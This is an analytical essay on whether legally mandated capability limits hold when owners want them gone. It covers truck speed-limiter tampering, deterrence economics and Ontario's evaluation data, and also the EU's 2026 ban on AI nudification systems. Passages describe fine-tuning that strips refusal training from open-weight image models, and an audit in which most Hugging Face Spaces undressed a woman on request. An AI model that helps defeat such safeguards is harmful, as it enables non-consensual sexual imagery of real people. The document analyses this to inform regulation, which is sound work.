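# Do Mandated Capability Limits Survive Owners Who Want Them Removed?

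## What a mandated capability limit is and how one can be lost

A capability limit is a part, setting or trained behaviour that stops a machine from doing something it could otherwise do. A truck's speed limiter, for example, is a maximum speed stored in the computer that controls the engine. When the truck reaches that speed, the computer cuts the fuel, and on level ground the truck goes no faster, even though the engine has spare power for carrying loads uphill. A capability limit is mandated when the law requires it, rather than the maker or owner choosing it. Governments have long mandated limits on trucks, electric bicycles and diesel engines. On 2 December 2026, a European Union (EU) rule began to impose one on artificial intelligence (AI) systems that can make fake nude pictures of real people.

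Nothing in the hardware marks a limit as mandated. In 2007 Canada's transport department sent questions to truck manufacturers while it was considering a compulsory speed limiter. Clarke (2007), in *Speed Limiters*, replied for the manufacturers' trade association that over half of the heaviest trucks sold already had limiters set at 70 miles per hour or less, because fleet owners wanted to save fuel or had other business reasons. A law requiring the same limit would add an obligation and somebody to enforce it, without changing the setting or the computer.

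### The four parts of a mandated limit

Every mandated limit has a legal rule, a mechanism, a key holder and a check. Europe's rule for trucks and buses dates from February 1992 and covers buses above ten tonnes and the heaviest goods vehicles. EU Monitor's *Directive 1992/6* (1992) gives its text.

A sensor measures how fast the gearbox's output shaft turns. The speed limiter's computer divides that rate by the rear axle ratio, multiplies by the distance the tyre covers in one turn, and compares the resulting road speed with the stored limit. The limiter therefore works only if somebody has entered the right tyre size and axle ratio, and an owner who fits different tyres has a legitimate reason to change the entries.

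The owner is usually the key holder, meaning whoever has the password, tool or access needed to change a limit. According to Clarke, truck buyers received a password with the vehicle and could replace it with one of their own. The software and cables needed to use it cost roughly $1,100 at the time. Such a password stops a hired driver from changing the setting but not the owner, whom a speed limiter law mostly needs to restrain.

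A setting check reads what the limiter is set to, while an outcome check measures what the machine does, such as its speed or exhaust. Setting checks on trucks were weak in 2007. The inspector's tool normally showed the current setting but not its history, though one manufacturer kept a count of changes. The Engine Manufacturers Association, whose reply accompanies Clarke's, added that a typing error in the tyre or axle entries looks the same as a deliberate false entry, and that nobody can tell afterwards when it happened. To confirm the entries, an inspector would have to compare them with the actual tyres and axle. Measuring the truck's speed on the road avoids these problems, but the road must be level because a limited truck can still coast downhill above its limit.

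According to a recital in the 1992 directive, speed limiters serve no purpose without "an adequate guarantee that no fraud is possible". Fifteen years later, Clarke saw no way to give that guarantee, because manufacturers have to let owners update the settings.

### Four ways of losing a limit

Tampering means removing a limiter, disabling it or feeding it false inputs, against the rules. An estimated 10 to 30% of heavy vehicles in Australia had tampered speed limiters, according to Transport Canada's *Learning from Others*, a study of countries that had required limiters for more than ten years.

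A workaround gets the forbidden result without touching the limiter. For example, a haulier could buy a truck with a mechanically controlled engine. Manufacturers built these engines as late as 2003, and nobody made an electronic limiter for them.

A permitted override is an exception that the rules allow. Some truck software lets the driver briefly exceed the set speed, and a mandate could allow or forbid that feature.

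A limit can be lost openly through repeal or quietly through lack of enforcement. Sweden, for example, had only 200 officers who specialised in heavy vehicles, and their device for reading limiter settings relied on a type of recorder that new trucks no longer carried.

A count of tampering misses the other three ways a limit can be lost. If most owners who dislike a limit buy machines that never had one, the count can stay near zero while the law achieves very little.

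### Why the tampering rate is hard to know

The tampering rate is the share of limited machines in use whose limiters have been tampered with. Measuring it properly requires inspecting a random sample of those machines with a check that catches every kind of tampering, which hardly anyone does. Transport Canada found that Britain and Sweden acknowledged a tampering problem but kept no statistics on it, and the top of Australia's estimated range is three times the bottom.

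Roadside stops produce the most figures, but those figures are biased. Police in Australia and Britain told the Canadian researchers that they used intelligence to pick out high-risk drivers and operators, and that this took many offenders off the road. This is a sensible way to use few officers, but it makes the sample unrepresentative. Suppose that 500 trucks in a fleet of 10,000 have tampered limiters, a rate of 5%. Officers following tips stop 200 trucks and find 60 of the 500. The rate among the stopped trucks is 30%, six times the true rate. Roadside stops can also underestimate tampering, because a setting check passes any truck that displays the right number, even if its tyre or axle entries are false.

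Surveys don't depend on whom the police choose to check, but they ask owners to admit to an offence, so their estimates tend to be low. Sales records are another source, most useful for defeat devices, which are hardware or software made to disable an emissions control or hide that it is off. An investigator who obtains a seller's books can count the units sold. The total omits sellers no investigator has found, and a sale does not prove that the buyer installed the product or left it in place.

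Industry testimony needs the same care. Clarke believed that tampering with truck limiters was not commonplace, which seems to contradict the Australian estimate. Both could be right, because the North American owners in question had mostly chosen their own limits, and few people tamper with a setting they chose themselves.

### Hosted models, open-weight models and their safeguards

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the model's outputs fit the examples it is given. A computer then calculates a reply or a picture from the finished weights and whatever the user types or uploads. No single weight works like the truck's speed setting.

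A safeguard is training or filtering meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. In refusal training, developers show the model many improper requests paired with refusals, and the resulting behavior is spread through the model's weights. A filter is a separate program that checks requests before the model receives them, or outputs before the user sees them.

Who can remove a capability limit depends on where the model's weights are. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and people use it over a network without access to its weights or filters. The provider can also quickly tighten a safeguard or close an abuser's account. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and alter, and users can leave out the filters. Its refusals are harder to remove, but fine-tuning can weaken them. Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished model on new examples, and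 it takes far less data and computing than the original training. People use it for ordinary purposes, such as teaching an image model a style of drawing, but it can also teach a model to depict a particular person.

People do this on a large scale. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) examined Hugging Face and Civitai, two sites where people share image models, and counted almost 35,000 downloadable variants made for deepfakes, which are realistic fake images of real people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Women were the targets of 96% of the variants, and the people depicted ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. These figures leave out files people shared elsewhere, and a download does not show what the user then made.

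### The EU ban on nudification systems

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, lists forbidden practices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two entries. One covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material. Both began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

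The ban applies mainly to providers, meaning those who develop a system, or have one developed, and put it on the market or into service under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. It is therefore an upstream control, which places the duty on makers, sellers or hosts instead of on each owner. A provider breaks the rule if the system is intended to make such material. A provider also breaks it if the system has another purpose but such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result that a user can get "without requiring significant technical modification", and the provider has not installed reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse.

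Only the second situation creates a capability limit in the full sense. The European Union states in a recital that providers may keep developing the technical ability to generate images, but they have to hold that ability back. The recital suggests doing this by cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, detecting abuse, and acting on complaints. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. Unlike a law that limits trucks to a set speed, this standard has no fixed figure and will change as safeguards improve.

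The ban permits overrides for pictures that the depicted person has explicitly consented to and for some medical uses. For child sexual abuse material, it permits them for police work and for safety testing where national law provides a defence.

According to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. The Commission's AI Office and national authorities have shared enforcement of the Act since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office chiefly supervises systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. A small firm that builds an app on a model downloaded from someone else will therefore usually answer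 to a national authority, but some countries are not ready. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament warned in late November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing the ban.

### How far the ban reaches downloadable models

The AI Act exempts most free and open-source systems, but not those that fall under Article 5, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. In principle, a company that publishes an image system that undresses people on request, with no safeguards, is therefore in breach whether it hosts the system or gives it away. During the negotiations, AlgorithmWatch (2026), which campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, had asked for a ban that covered only systems without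 adequate safeguards and did not endanger open-source development. The final text partly met that request. What a provider is expected to do after someone defeats a safeguard depends partly on how the provider released the system, and the text gives open-source releases as the example.

Problems arise once a copy of the model has left the provider. If a user has to fine-tune the model before it will produce the forbidden pictures, the original provider may argue that this was a "significant technical modification" and that it is therefore not responsible. The amendment does not define "significant technical modification". Loading a ready-made variant from a sharing site takes much less effort than training one, and a regulator could reasonably treat the two differently.

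The person who made the variant may also count as a provider, and a variant built to undress people clearly has a forbidden purpose. But under the Act, a system is placed on the market only if it is supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", even where the supply is free, so a hobbyist who uploads a file and earns nothing from it could at least argue that they have not done this. A private individual who runs the file at home is even harder to reach, because the Act's duties on users do not bind people engaged in purely personal, non-professional activity. The mandated limit therefore does not apply to that private use, though criminal law may still apply to what the person makes.

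The platforms in between are a harder case than either. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) investigated Spaces, which are tools that run on Hugging Face's cloud, so users don't have to download anything. The group, a European nonprofit, gave the most popular image-editing Spaces a plain six-word request to undress a woman. Seven of the top nine complied, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026), whereas Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests. Only 3% of the Spaces that AI Forensics audited showed any sign of moderation. The group also set up its own Spaces to see what people would ask for. Of the requests it received, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person.

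This was an outcome check that took little effort. It dates from July 2026, four months before the ban applied, so it measures the problem as it stood before the ban and cannot show whether the ban works. It does show that hosting is no protection by itself, because a host can be able to enforce a limit and still not do so. It is uncertain whether the law obliges a platform to enforce one, because the ban covers those who place a system on the market, put it into service or use it, and a platform that passes on other people's systems may do none of these.

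### Robots and other machinery

EU law on AI in robots is at an earlier stage. In 2026 the European Union decided to regulate AI in machinery mainly through the annex of the 2023 Machinery Regulation that contains its health and safety requirements. It instructed the Commission to add requirements for AI that serves as a safety component of a machine and for AI systems that are themselves machinery. The new requirements must give protection consistent with the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which cover matters such as risk management and cybersecurity, and must apply by 2 August 2028.

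The instruction sets no top speed or maximum force for a robot and has no clause on owners who tamper. Any limit on speed or force has to come from elsewhere in machinery law.

The 2026 text does define a safety component as one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Software that slows a robot arm when a person comes near would qualify, but software that slows the arm only to save electricity would not, unless its failure put somebody at risk. Both programs could hold the arm to the same speed, much as a fleet owner's fuel-saving setting and a legal maximum can be the same number in a truck's engine computer.

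## When an owner gains by removing a limit

Tampering costs money and carries a legal risk, so an owner needs a reason to do it. The decision fits on one line. An owner gains by removing a limit if

B > c + pF + L

where B is the benefit of running the machine without the limit, c is the price of removal, p is the chance of being caught, F is the fine, and L stands for other expected losses, such as a void warranty or a lost job. The product pF is the expected fine. A 10% chance of paying €1,000, for example, counts as €100.

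The line above is a simple case of a rule that the economist Becker (1974) proposed in *Crime and Punishment* for all offences, from murder to traffic violations. On this view, people offend when they expect more from the offence than from any other use of their time and money. Becker wrote the expected value of an offence as pU(Y − F) + (1 − p)U(Y), where Y is the gain and U is the satisfaction a person gets from a given sum. For somebody who is indifferent to risk, this comes to Y − pF. Replacing Y with B − c − L and requiring the result to be above zero gives the line. Becker counted pleasure as well as money in the gain, so B can include the enjoyment of a faster e-bike.

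### A worked example with Dutch prices

Delhaye, Van Essen and colleagues (2016), in *Consideration of the role of speed limiters in light commercial vehicle CO2*, report that Dutch tuning companies quoted €260 to €435 to adjust or remove a van's speed limiter. The researchers interviewed these companies, which alter the settings of engine computers, and sometimes posed as customers. They collected the prices for the European Commission, which was considering whether to reward van makers for fitting limiters. The Dutch fine for tampering with a heavy vehicle's limiter and its digital tachograph, which records its speed, was €4,400.

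The figures in this example are for different types of vehicle. Vans did not need a limiter, and the fine applied to trucks and buses, for which a full engine retune cost €699 to €1,999. The example therefore shows how the terms combine and does not describe any actual haulier. Every value of p is an assumption, and L is zero.

| Assumed chance of being caught in a year | Expected fine per year | Yearly benefit above which removal pays, if it lasts one year | The same, if it lasts five years |
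|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | €0 | €260–435 | €52–87 |
| 1% | €44 | €304–479 | €96–131 |
| 5% | €220 | €480–655 | €272–307 |
| 10% | €440 | €700–875 | €492–527 |
| 25% | €1,100 | €1,360–1,535 | €1,152–1,187 |

The last column spreads the price of removal evenly over five years and ignores the cost of a second removal after a fine.

Suppose that a truck without its limiter earns an extra €10 a week, or about €500 a year. Removal pays for itself within the first year if the chance of being caught is 1%, but not if it is 10%. At 10%, even over five years, it only just pays at the cheapest quote. In the one-year case, the tuning company's price deters the owner more than the expected fine does until the chance of being caught reaches somewhere between 6 and 10%.

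The chance of being caught is the chance that somebody checks the vehicle multiplied by the chance that the check finds the tampering. According to Delhaye and colleagues, periodic inspections of heavy vehicles looked for a plate showing the right speed and for intact seals, and measured the top speed only if the equipment was available. Inspectors withheld approval from vehicles that failed but did not report them to the police. Where inspectors do measure speed, this mostly affects c, because the owner has to have the limit restored before each inspection and removed again afterwards. At the van prices, that would cost €520 to €870 a year.

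A truck without a limiter is easy to spot on the motorway because it overtakes all the other trucks. The owner can keep p low by driving at the legal speed, but then gets nothing for the money spent on removing the limiter. A van without a limiter doesn't stand out, because it shares the road with cars that may legally go as fast.

F also depends on what an inspector can prove. The fine for a limiter that did not work was €2,000, so an owner who could pass tampering off as a breakdown risked less than half the fine for tampering. As for L, retuning often ended the engine's warranty at once and could damage the engine. Removal therefore costs less on an older truck whose warranty has expired.

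### The firm and the driver

The owner's benefit from removing a limit, B, can be negative. The tuning companies said that they very rarely removed a truck's limiter and much more often lowered its top speed, usually to about 85 km/h when the legal setting was 90. The haulage firms that asked for this expected some fuel savings and, above all, fewer accidents. Such a firm would lose money by removing its limiters even if there were no police on the road.

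Hired truck drivers do not pay for the diesel that a speed limiter saves. In a 2007 survey by the research foundation of OOIDA, an association of American truckers, more than 80% of company drivers said they would rather work for a carrier that did not require a limiter, because limiters made it harder to deliver on time. The foundation sent about 15,000 questionnaires to the association's members and received 3,422 replies, so drivers who resented limiters may have been more likely to answer. Even so, company drivers very likely do prefer carriers that don't require limiters.

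But a driver who wants the limit gone usually cannot remove it, because the firm has the password and does not want the limit removed. The driver would also have to pay the tuning company out of wages, and two American surveys found that most carriers would dismiss a driver for tampering. Suppose losing the job costs a driver €10,000 in missed pay and the employer notices tampering one time in ten. That adds €1,000 to L, more than twice the expected fine at the same odds.

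Unlike fleet owners, owner-drivers drive the trucks whose limiters they control. American surveys cited by Delhaye and colleagues found limiters in use on 60 to 63% of company-owned trucks, and a later investigation put the figure for fleets at 75 to 80%, but OOIDA contended that owner-drivers typically went without. Owner-drivers pay for their own fuel, but they can save it by easing off the accelerator, so a limiter is mainly useful to owners who have to control someone else's speed.

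Firms can profit from speed too. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Profiling heavy vehicle speeding* lists pay schemes that reward fast trips, competition for places at the front of loading queues, and customers who fine hauliers for missing a deadline. If a late delivery costs more than the fuel saved by going slowly, B turns positive for the firm. The firm and its driver then both want the limit removed, so the firm's control of the password no longer protects the limit.

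New South Wales once ran a scheme that put the loss on the firm regardless of the driver's intent. Each time police or a camera caught a heavy vehicle at 15 km/h or more over the limit, the state recorded a strike against its registration, and three strikes within three years took the vehicle off the road for 28 days. Between January 2003 and April 2011, 12,107 vehicles received at least one strike, but only 422 received three or more. A firm calculating L would have had to multiply a month's lost earnings by a small probability.

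### The first break and the copies

So far c has been a fixed price. For a limit held in software, it depends on how many people want the limit gone. Somebody has to work out how to defeat the limiter the first time, which takes skill and equipment. Repeating the job on an identical machine takes much less. If the first break costs K, n users share that cost, and each further copy costs m, then

c = K/n + m

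Suppose it costs €100,000 to break a limit for the first time, and each customer then needs a €50 workshop visit to have it removed. If 100 customers split the initial cost, each pays €1,050 in total. With 1,000 customers, each pays €150, and with 10,000, each pays €60. If users can install the change themselves for free, a million of them splitting the initial cost would pay €0.10 each.

Dutch prices fit this pattern. Retuning a van cost between €249 and €599, well below the price for a truck. When Delhaye and colleagues asked two of the companies why trucks cost more, one said the equipment was more expensive, and the other added that the cost of equipment and software was spread over fewer sales. Some companies advertised limiter removal for €50 to €100, though this price may have applied only to customers who were also paying for more engine power. Once a company has opened the engine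 computer for one purpose, changing another setting takes little extra work. A mandated limit is therefore cheaper to remove if it shares a computer with settings that many people want changed for other reasons.

The companies also reported that vehicle makers kept tightening the security of engine computers. This raises K, which adds much to the price only when there are few customers. In the invented case, doubling K adds €1,000 to the price for each of 100 customers but only €10 for each of 10,000. Makers do better to raise m by giving each machine its own password, so that breaking into one does not unlock the others. American truck makers do this, but they give the password to the truck's owner.

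Music companies faced the same problem, with no workshop involved. *Structural Laws and the Puzzle of Regulating Behavior* (Cheng, 2006) recounts how record and technology firms formed a consortium in 1998 to develop a copy-protected format. Consultants and academics cracked the proposed protections, and by May 2001 the project was on hold. Cheng conceded that a cracking program spreads more easily than a physical tool, but expected most people to lack the skill to find and use one, or to fear catching a virus from it. This argument concerns m, and it weakens whenever somebody writes an easier program.

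Open-weight AI models fit the formula closely. The deepfake variants on Hugging Face and Civitai averaged roughly 430 downloads each. The person who fine-tuned a variant bore K, while those who downloaded it spent almost nothing. A user who finds a way past a hosted model's safeguards can also share it, but the provider can fix the flaw for everyone at once, so K is spread over fewer people.

### Fines and the chance of being caught

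A government that wants less tampering can raise any term on the right-hand side. Governments have traditionally raised F or p. If only their product matters, catching 5% of offenders and fining them €4,400 deters as much as catching 0.5% and fining them €44,000, because the expected fine is €220 either way. The second policy needs far fewer inspectors. Becker showed that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to let p fall towards zero and raise the punishment to match.

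Becker thought offenders tend to like risk. Judges and others with experience of the courts generally held that changing the chance of conviction (p) had more effect than changing the sentence (F), and early statistical work on seven serious crimes mostly agreed. In Becker's model, this holds only for people who like risk. Halving p while doubling F leaves the average loss the same but makes the outcome more of a gamble. That gamble deters such people less than a smaller but more likely punishment would.

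The model also implies that some tampering is worth tolerating. Becker looked for the values of p and F that minimized the sum of the harm from offences and the cost of catching and punishing offenders. Past some point, catching one more offender costs more than the harm it prevents.

The main objection is that a heavier fine cannot make up for a tiny chance of being caught. Cheng cites research in which a 50% chance of punishment had some deterrent effect and a 10% chance had almost none. The research comes from experimental psychology, so those percentages may not carry over to hauliers. Cheng separately argues that very large fines for minor offences strike people as unfair. Police and prosecutors who agree become reluctant to enforce the law, so raising F can lower p.

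The inequality also omits what other owners do. In tax studies that Cheng cites, evasion rose after the authorities announced tougher enforcement, because taxpayers took the announcement as a sign that others were cheating. Some Australian truck drivers, however, behave as Becker would predict. They regard speeding fines as a necessary cost of doing business, according to the Australian Institute of Criminology.

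### Duties on people other than the owner

In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they might be able to prevent but neither commit nor chiefly profit from. Such gatekeepers include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. The obvious gatekeeper for speed limiters is the tuning company. Driving a retuned vehicle was illegal in the Netherlands, but the company that retuned it committed no offence. If the company had risked a fine, it would have charged for that risk or stopped offering the service, and c would have risen for all its customers. Inspectors could also find tuning companies more easily than altered vehicles, because the companies advertise.

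The EU's ban on nudification systems applies similar reasoning when it requires providers of general image tools to install safeguards. A provider whose system exists to undress people in images is itself a cause of the harm, rather than just someone in a position to prevent it.

Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, points out that gatekeepers such as law firms, investment banks and accountants depend financially on the clients they are supposed to watch, and may try harder to escape liability than to prevent wrongdoing. A tuning company has a stronger conflict of interest, because some of its customers come specifically to have a limit removed. It could have them sign a declaration that the vehicle will stay off public roads, and go on removing limits. Tuch adds that several gatekeepers often work on the same transaction. With a truck, the manufacturer, the dealer and the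 inspector could each leave enforcement to the others.

Some laws go further and make firms police other firms. *The New Gatekeepers* describes rules that require a company to include in its contracts a right to inspect third parties, and to pressure or punish those that break the law. This helps regulators who are short of staff, but badly designed rules give private companies public powers without making them accountable to anyone.

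### Making the violation difficult

Cheng argues that legislatures rely too much on prohibition and punishment, and should more often use "structural laws", which make a violation more troublesome or less profitable. Suppose the post office collected letters in open wicker baskets and neighbours kept stealing the letters. A legislature could increase the penalty for theft and post officers beside a few of the baskets. It could also require steel boxes, and hardly anybody would then try to steal the letters. Some structural laws, such as those providing for speed cameras, raise p and still depend on punishment, while others, such as a compulsory limiter, raise c and work mostly without it.

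Cheng's best evidence comes from American income tax. Employers deduct tax from wages before paying workers, and official estimates for 1985, 1988 and 1992 put the share of tax lost on wages below 1%. Banks report interest to the tax authority but don't deduct tax from it, and the loss on interest was 2 to 3%. For self-employed people outside farming, who mostly reported their own income, the loss was 32 to 35%.

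The comparison with tax withholding makes limiters look more effective than they are, though. An employer who deducts tax usually has nothing to gain from a worker's evasion, although Cheng notes that some collude. A truck's owner often holds the key to the limiter and would profit from removing it. Withholding is more like a hosted AI model, where the provider controls the safeguard, than a limiter in the owner's possession.

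Part of Cheng's theory comes from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who argued in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) that software regulates what people do online, much as law does. By Cheng's account, Lessig also held that such control has to be effective but need not be perfect, and that governments can regulate programmers because programmers are easy to find. Lessig also raised the main objection, which is that if governments can write rules into software, control becomes easy to impose and hard to see, and people do not protest against a rule they have not noticed. Cheng replies that such laws need more publicity and public participation, and that leaving them unused would be an overreaction. The objection is stronger for AI services than for trucks, because a truck driver feels the limiter cut in, while somebody using an AI service may never learn which requests a filter blocks.

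To curb speeding, Cheng suggested setting the limiters already in American cars to the highest speed limit of any state. Manufacturers had set them far higher, at 137 miles per hour on one BMW, to protect the tyres. Drivers who disabled the limiters were of "minimal concern" to Cheng, who thought that most people would not know how and that police could easily pick out the rest. But a driver does not need to know how if a company will do it for €260, or if a stranger has already published the method. Cheng's point about policing is stronger, because a structural law reduces the number of violators until the police can deal with them one by one. That is good enough where each violator does a little harm, but not where a single copy without the limit can do most of the harm.

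## Roadside checks and speed measurements of trucks

On 1 January 2009, Ontario and Quebec became the first places in North America to require speed limiters on heavy trucks. Ontario's rule covers electronically controlled trucks of about 11.8 tonnes or more built since 1995. It caps their speed at 105 km/h, which is 5 km/h above the highest legal speed on the province's roads. These trucks already had the limiter software, so owners only had to enter the speed, and they kept the password to the software. A driver or firm that broke the rule usually paid a fine of 390 Canadian dollars.

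Nine years later, researchers at Ontario's transport ministry reported on how the rule had worked. *Evaluation of Ontario’s Speed Limiter Program for Large Trucks* (Plonka, Byrne and colleagues, 2018) draws on roadside stops, a speed survey and police crash records. The ministry was evaluating its own program, but it published enough figures for readers to reach different conclusions.

### The 496 speeding trucks

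Between August 2014 and August 2015, ministry officers measured truck speeds with laser guns on Ontario's 100 km/h motorways. When they stopped a truck for speeding, they plugged a reader into its engine computer to check the limiter setting. Plonka and colleagues analysed the 496 stopped trucks from Ontario and Quebec, whose drivers presumably knew the rule.

The reader showed the lawful 105 km/h on 239 trucks (48%) and a higher setting on 113 (23%). It gave no reading on 138 (28%), and six drivers refused the test.

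Officers could charge the 113 and the six on the spot, but the other 377 were harder to charge. Ontario law lets an officer assume that a truck doing 115 km/h or more has no limiter set, whatever the reader shows. Below that speed, a driver whose truck showed 105 or gave no reading faced no limiter charge.

Plonka and colleagues concluded that the drivers of the 239 trucks were "consciously defying the legislation". They suspected false entries for values that the reader did not display, such as tyre size. They also noted that 132 of the 239 were travelling at 110 to 114 km/h, just below the speed needed for a limiter charge.

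That conclusion is too confident. Ontario set its threshold at 115 km/h because, according to the ministry, a properly limited truck may exceed 105 when coasting downhill, though not 115. Of the 239 trucks, 208 were below 115. The researchers had each truck's speed and its setting but not the gradient of the road, so their data cannot distinguish coasting trucks from tampered ones.

There are other innocent explanations for speeds above the limit. In a 2007 letter to Transport Canada, the Engine Manufacturers Association described factory options that let a truck gain extra speed downhill for the next climb or give economical drivers a higher limit. Plonka and colleagues list abuse of the second option as a kind of tampering. A 5% error in the tyre entry could also let a truck set to 105 km/h do about 110.

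The spread of speeds is inconclusive. If drivers had been choosing a speed just under the threshold, many should have been doing 113 or 114, but only 24 were, compared with 105 at 109 or 110. The counts drop quickly above 110, as they might if most of the trucks were coasting or had slightly wrong entries. But an owner who wanted a modest gain might well aim for 110, and the counts at 107 and 108 may be low only because officers let those trucks pass.

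The remaining 31 trucks, 6% of those stopped, were doing 116 or more, and one was doing 136. A slope does not explain those speeds well, so these trucks are the part of the ministry's 48% that the evidence supports well.

The 138 missing readings are just as ambiguous. Plonka and colleagues report a suggestion that many of these drivers had blocked the reader. But the Engine Manufacturers Association had warned in 2007 that inspectors would need several versions of hardware and software even for a single maker's engines, and would have to keep updating them, so some readings may have been missing because the equipment didn't work with the truck. The owners of the 113 trucks with a higher setting had not hidden it. The researchers guessed that some had never changed the factory setting because they drove mostly outside the two provinces.

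A conclusive check is possible but slow. In March 2026 police in Okayama, Japan, became suspicious of a large truck that had exceeded 90 km/h, the Japanese limiter setting, on an expressway. Chugoku Transport & Tourism Bureau's notice *「スピードリミッター」の不正改造車に整備命令！* (2026) reports that officials tested the truck at an inspection station, measured 108 km/h, confirmed that somebody had raised the limiter's working speed, and ordered the user to have it repaired. The session lasted 50 minutes and dealt with one truck.

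### What all trucks were doing

The 496 trucks were all speeding, so they cannot be used to estimate Ontario's tampering rate. For a broader sample, officers measured the speeds of 1,139 large trucks on ten occasions between December 2015 and January 2016. Of these, 20.5% were going faster than 105 km/h, and the most common speed was exactly 105 km/h. Officers also measured the speeds of 47 large buses, which were not required to have limiters. Among the buses, 92% exceeded 105 km/h, and the most common speed was 112 km/h.

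The officers picked convenient times and places, and they measured only 47 buses. Still, a gap that wide is very unlikely to be due to chance, and it is hard to see why so many truck drivers would settle on 105 km/h if most limiters weren't working. The law cannot account for the whole difference, because many large fleets had limited their trucks before 2009.

If the trucks above 105 km/h in the survey resembled those that officers stopped in the pilot, the two samples together give a very rough range for tampering of about 1% to 16% of all trucks on the road. The low figure counts only trucks with a lawful setting and a speed too high for coasting to explain. The high figure assumes that every fast truck with a lawful setting or no reading had been tampered with. Both figures exclude altered trucks that were going slowly when they passed the officers.

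### Crashes before and after the law

Plonka and colleagues compared police crash reports from 2006–2008 with those from 2010–2012. They looked at drivers whose actions the police thought might have contributed to a collision, and calculated the share who had been speeding. Using a share instead of a count allows for changes in how much people drove.

| Drivers at fault in collisions on 100 km/h roads | Speeding, 2006–2008 | Speeding, 2010–2012 |
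|---|---|---|
| Large trucks | 46 of 4,320 (1.1%) | 11 of 3,817 (0.3%) |
| All other vehicles | 1,544 of 41,928 (3.7%) | 1,117 of 43,694 (2.6%) |

The share fell by 73% for truck drivers and by 30% for everyone else. Truck drivers' share ended up 61% lower than if it had followed the general trend, which would have put about 28 speeding truck drivers in the later period instead of 11. It is fairly certain that truck drivers' share fell by more, but the size of the difference is uncertain because the counts, 46 and 11, are small. A standard 95% interval around the 61% runs from roughly 25% to 80%.

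A second result makes it less certain how much the limiter contributed. On roads with a limit of 80 km/h, the share of at-fault truck drivers who were speeding also fell, from 1.37% to 0.56% (29 drivers to 9), which was 53% more than the general trend. Plonka and colleagues reasonably took this as a sign that truckers were not making up lost time on slower roads. But a truck limited to 105 km/h can still exceed an 80 km/h limit by 25 km/h. The counts are small enough that the drop could be chance. If it was not, something besides the limiter was making truck drivers slow down, and it may have had the same effect on the motorways.

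The share of truck collisions in which another vehicle hit the truck from behind hardly changed, from 10.0% before the law to 10.5% after. Opponents had predicted that cars would run into the back of slower trucks, and they also argued this in court, without lasting success.

Crash figures from Japan are also hard to attribute to limiters, which the country required on large trucks from September 2003. The transport ministry (MLIT) report *大型貨物自動車のスピードリミッタ装着の効果の概略* covers fatal expressway crashes in which a large truck travelling above 90 km/h ran into another vehicle. These averaged 24.5 a year from 1997 to 2002 and fell 47%, to 13, in fiscal 2004. But only about 30% of large trucks had limiters by then, and the number of crashes had already dropped to 14 in 2003, so most of the fall came too early for limiters to explain it.

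For the European Union, Transport & Mobility Leuven's *Evaluation study on Speed Limitation Devices* (2013) found no break in the accident trend and no clear change in measured speeds. The consultants estimated that limiters prevented about 50 deaths a year, but they based this figure on a model of how fast trucks would have gone without limiters.

### Tampering rates in other countries

The highest estimate for a country with a mandate is still the 10 to 30% that Transport Canada reported for Australia. European figures are far lower. Delhaye and colleagues collected Polish and Dutch inspection records and British speed measurements. The Department for Transport's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain* (2025) gives a newer British figure.

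| Country and period | Vehicles | Method | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, about 2008 | Heavy vehicles | Estimate | 10–30% tampered | Transport Canada |
| Poland, 2008–2011 | 31,675 heavy vehicles | Roadside inspection | 0.2–0.7% a year | Delhaye and colleagues |
| Netherlands, 2006–2007 | 1,310 trucks | Roadside inspection | 12 trucks (0.9%) | Delhaye and colleagues |
| Netherlands, 2005–2007 | 647 coaches | Roadside inspection | 21 coaches (3.2%) | Delhaye and colleagues |
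| Netherlands, 2014 | 11,375 heavy vehicles | Roadside inspection | About a dozen (0.1%) | Delhaye and colleagues |
| Britain, 2007–2014 | Articulated trucks on motorways | Speed measurement | About 1% above 60 mph | Delhaye and colleagues |
| Britain, 2024 | Articulated trucks on motorways | Speed measurement | 2% above 60 mph | Department for Transport |

European governments mostly agreed. Transport & Mobility Leuven surveyed the 27 EU member states and found no evidence of significant limiter fraud in the 17 replies, although Hungary reported trouble with manipulated limiters. Few of these governments had counted cases, so their replies are weak support.

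### Why the figures are so far apart

Part of the gap comes from how officials chose which trucks to check. Australian police targeted likely offenders, which pushes up any rate calculated from their stops. The Polish records suggest a similar effect. Inspectors there checked 6,296 vehicles in 2009 and 12,595 in 2010 but found 40 cases each year, so the rate halved. They may already have been stopping the most suspicious trucks in 2009, so that the extra checks in 2010 mostly covered compliant ones. They may also have checked each truck less thoroughly in 2010.

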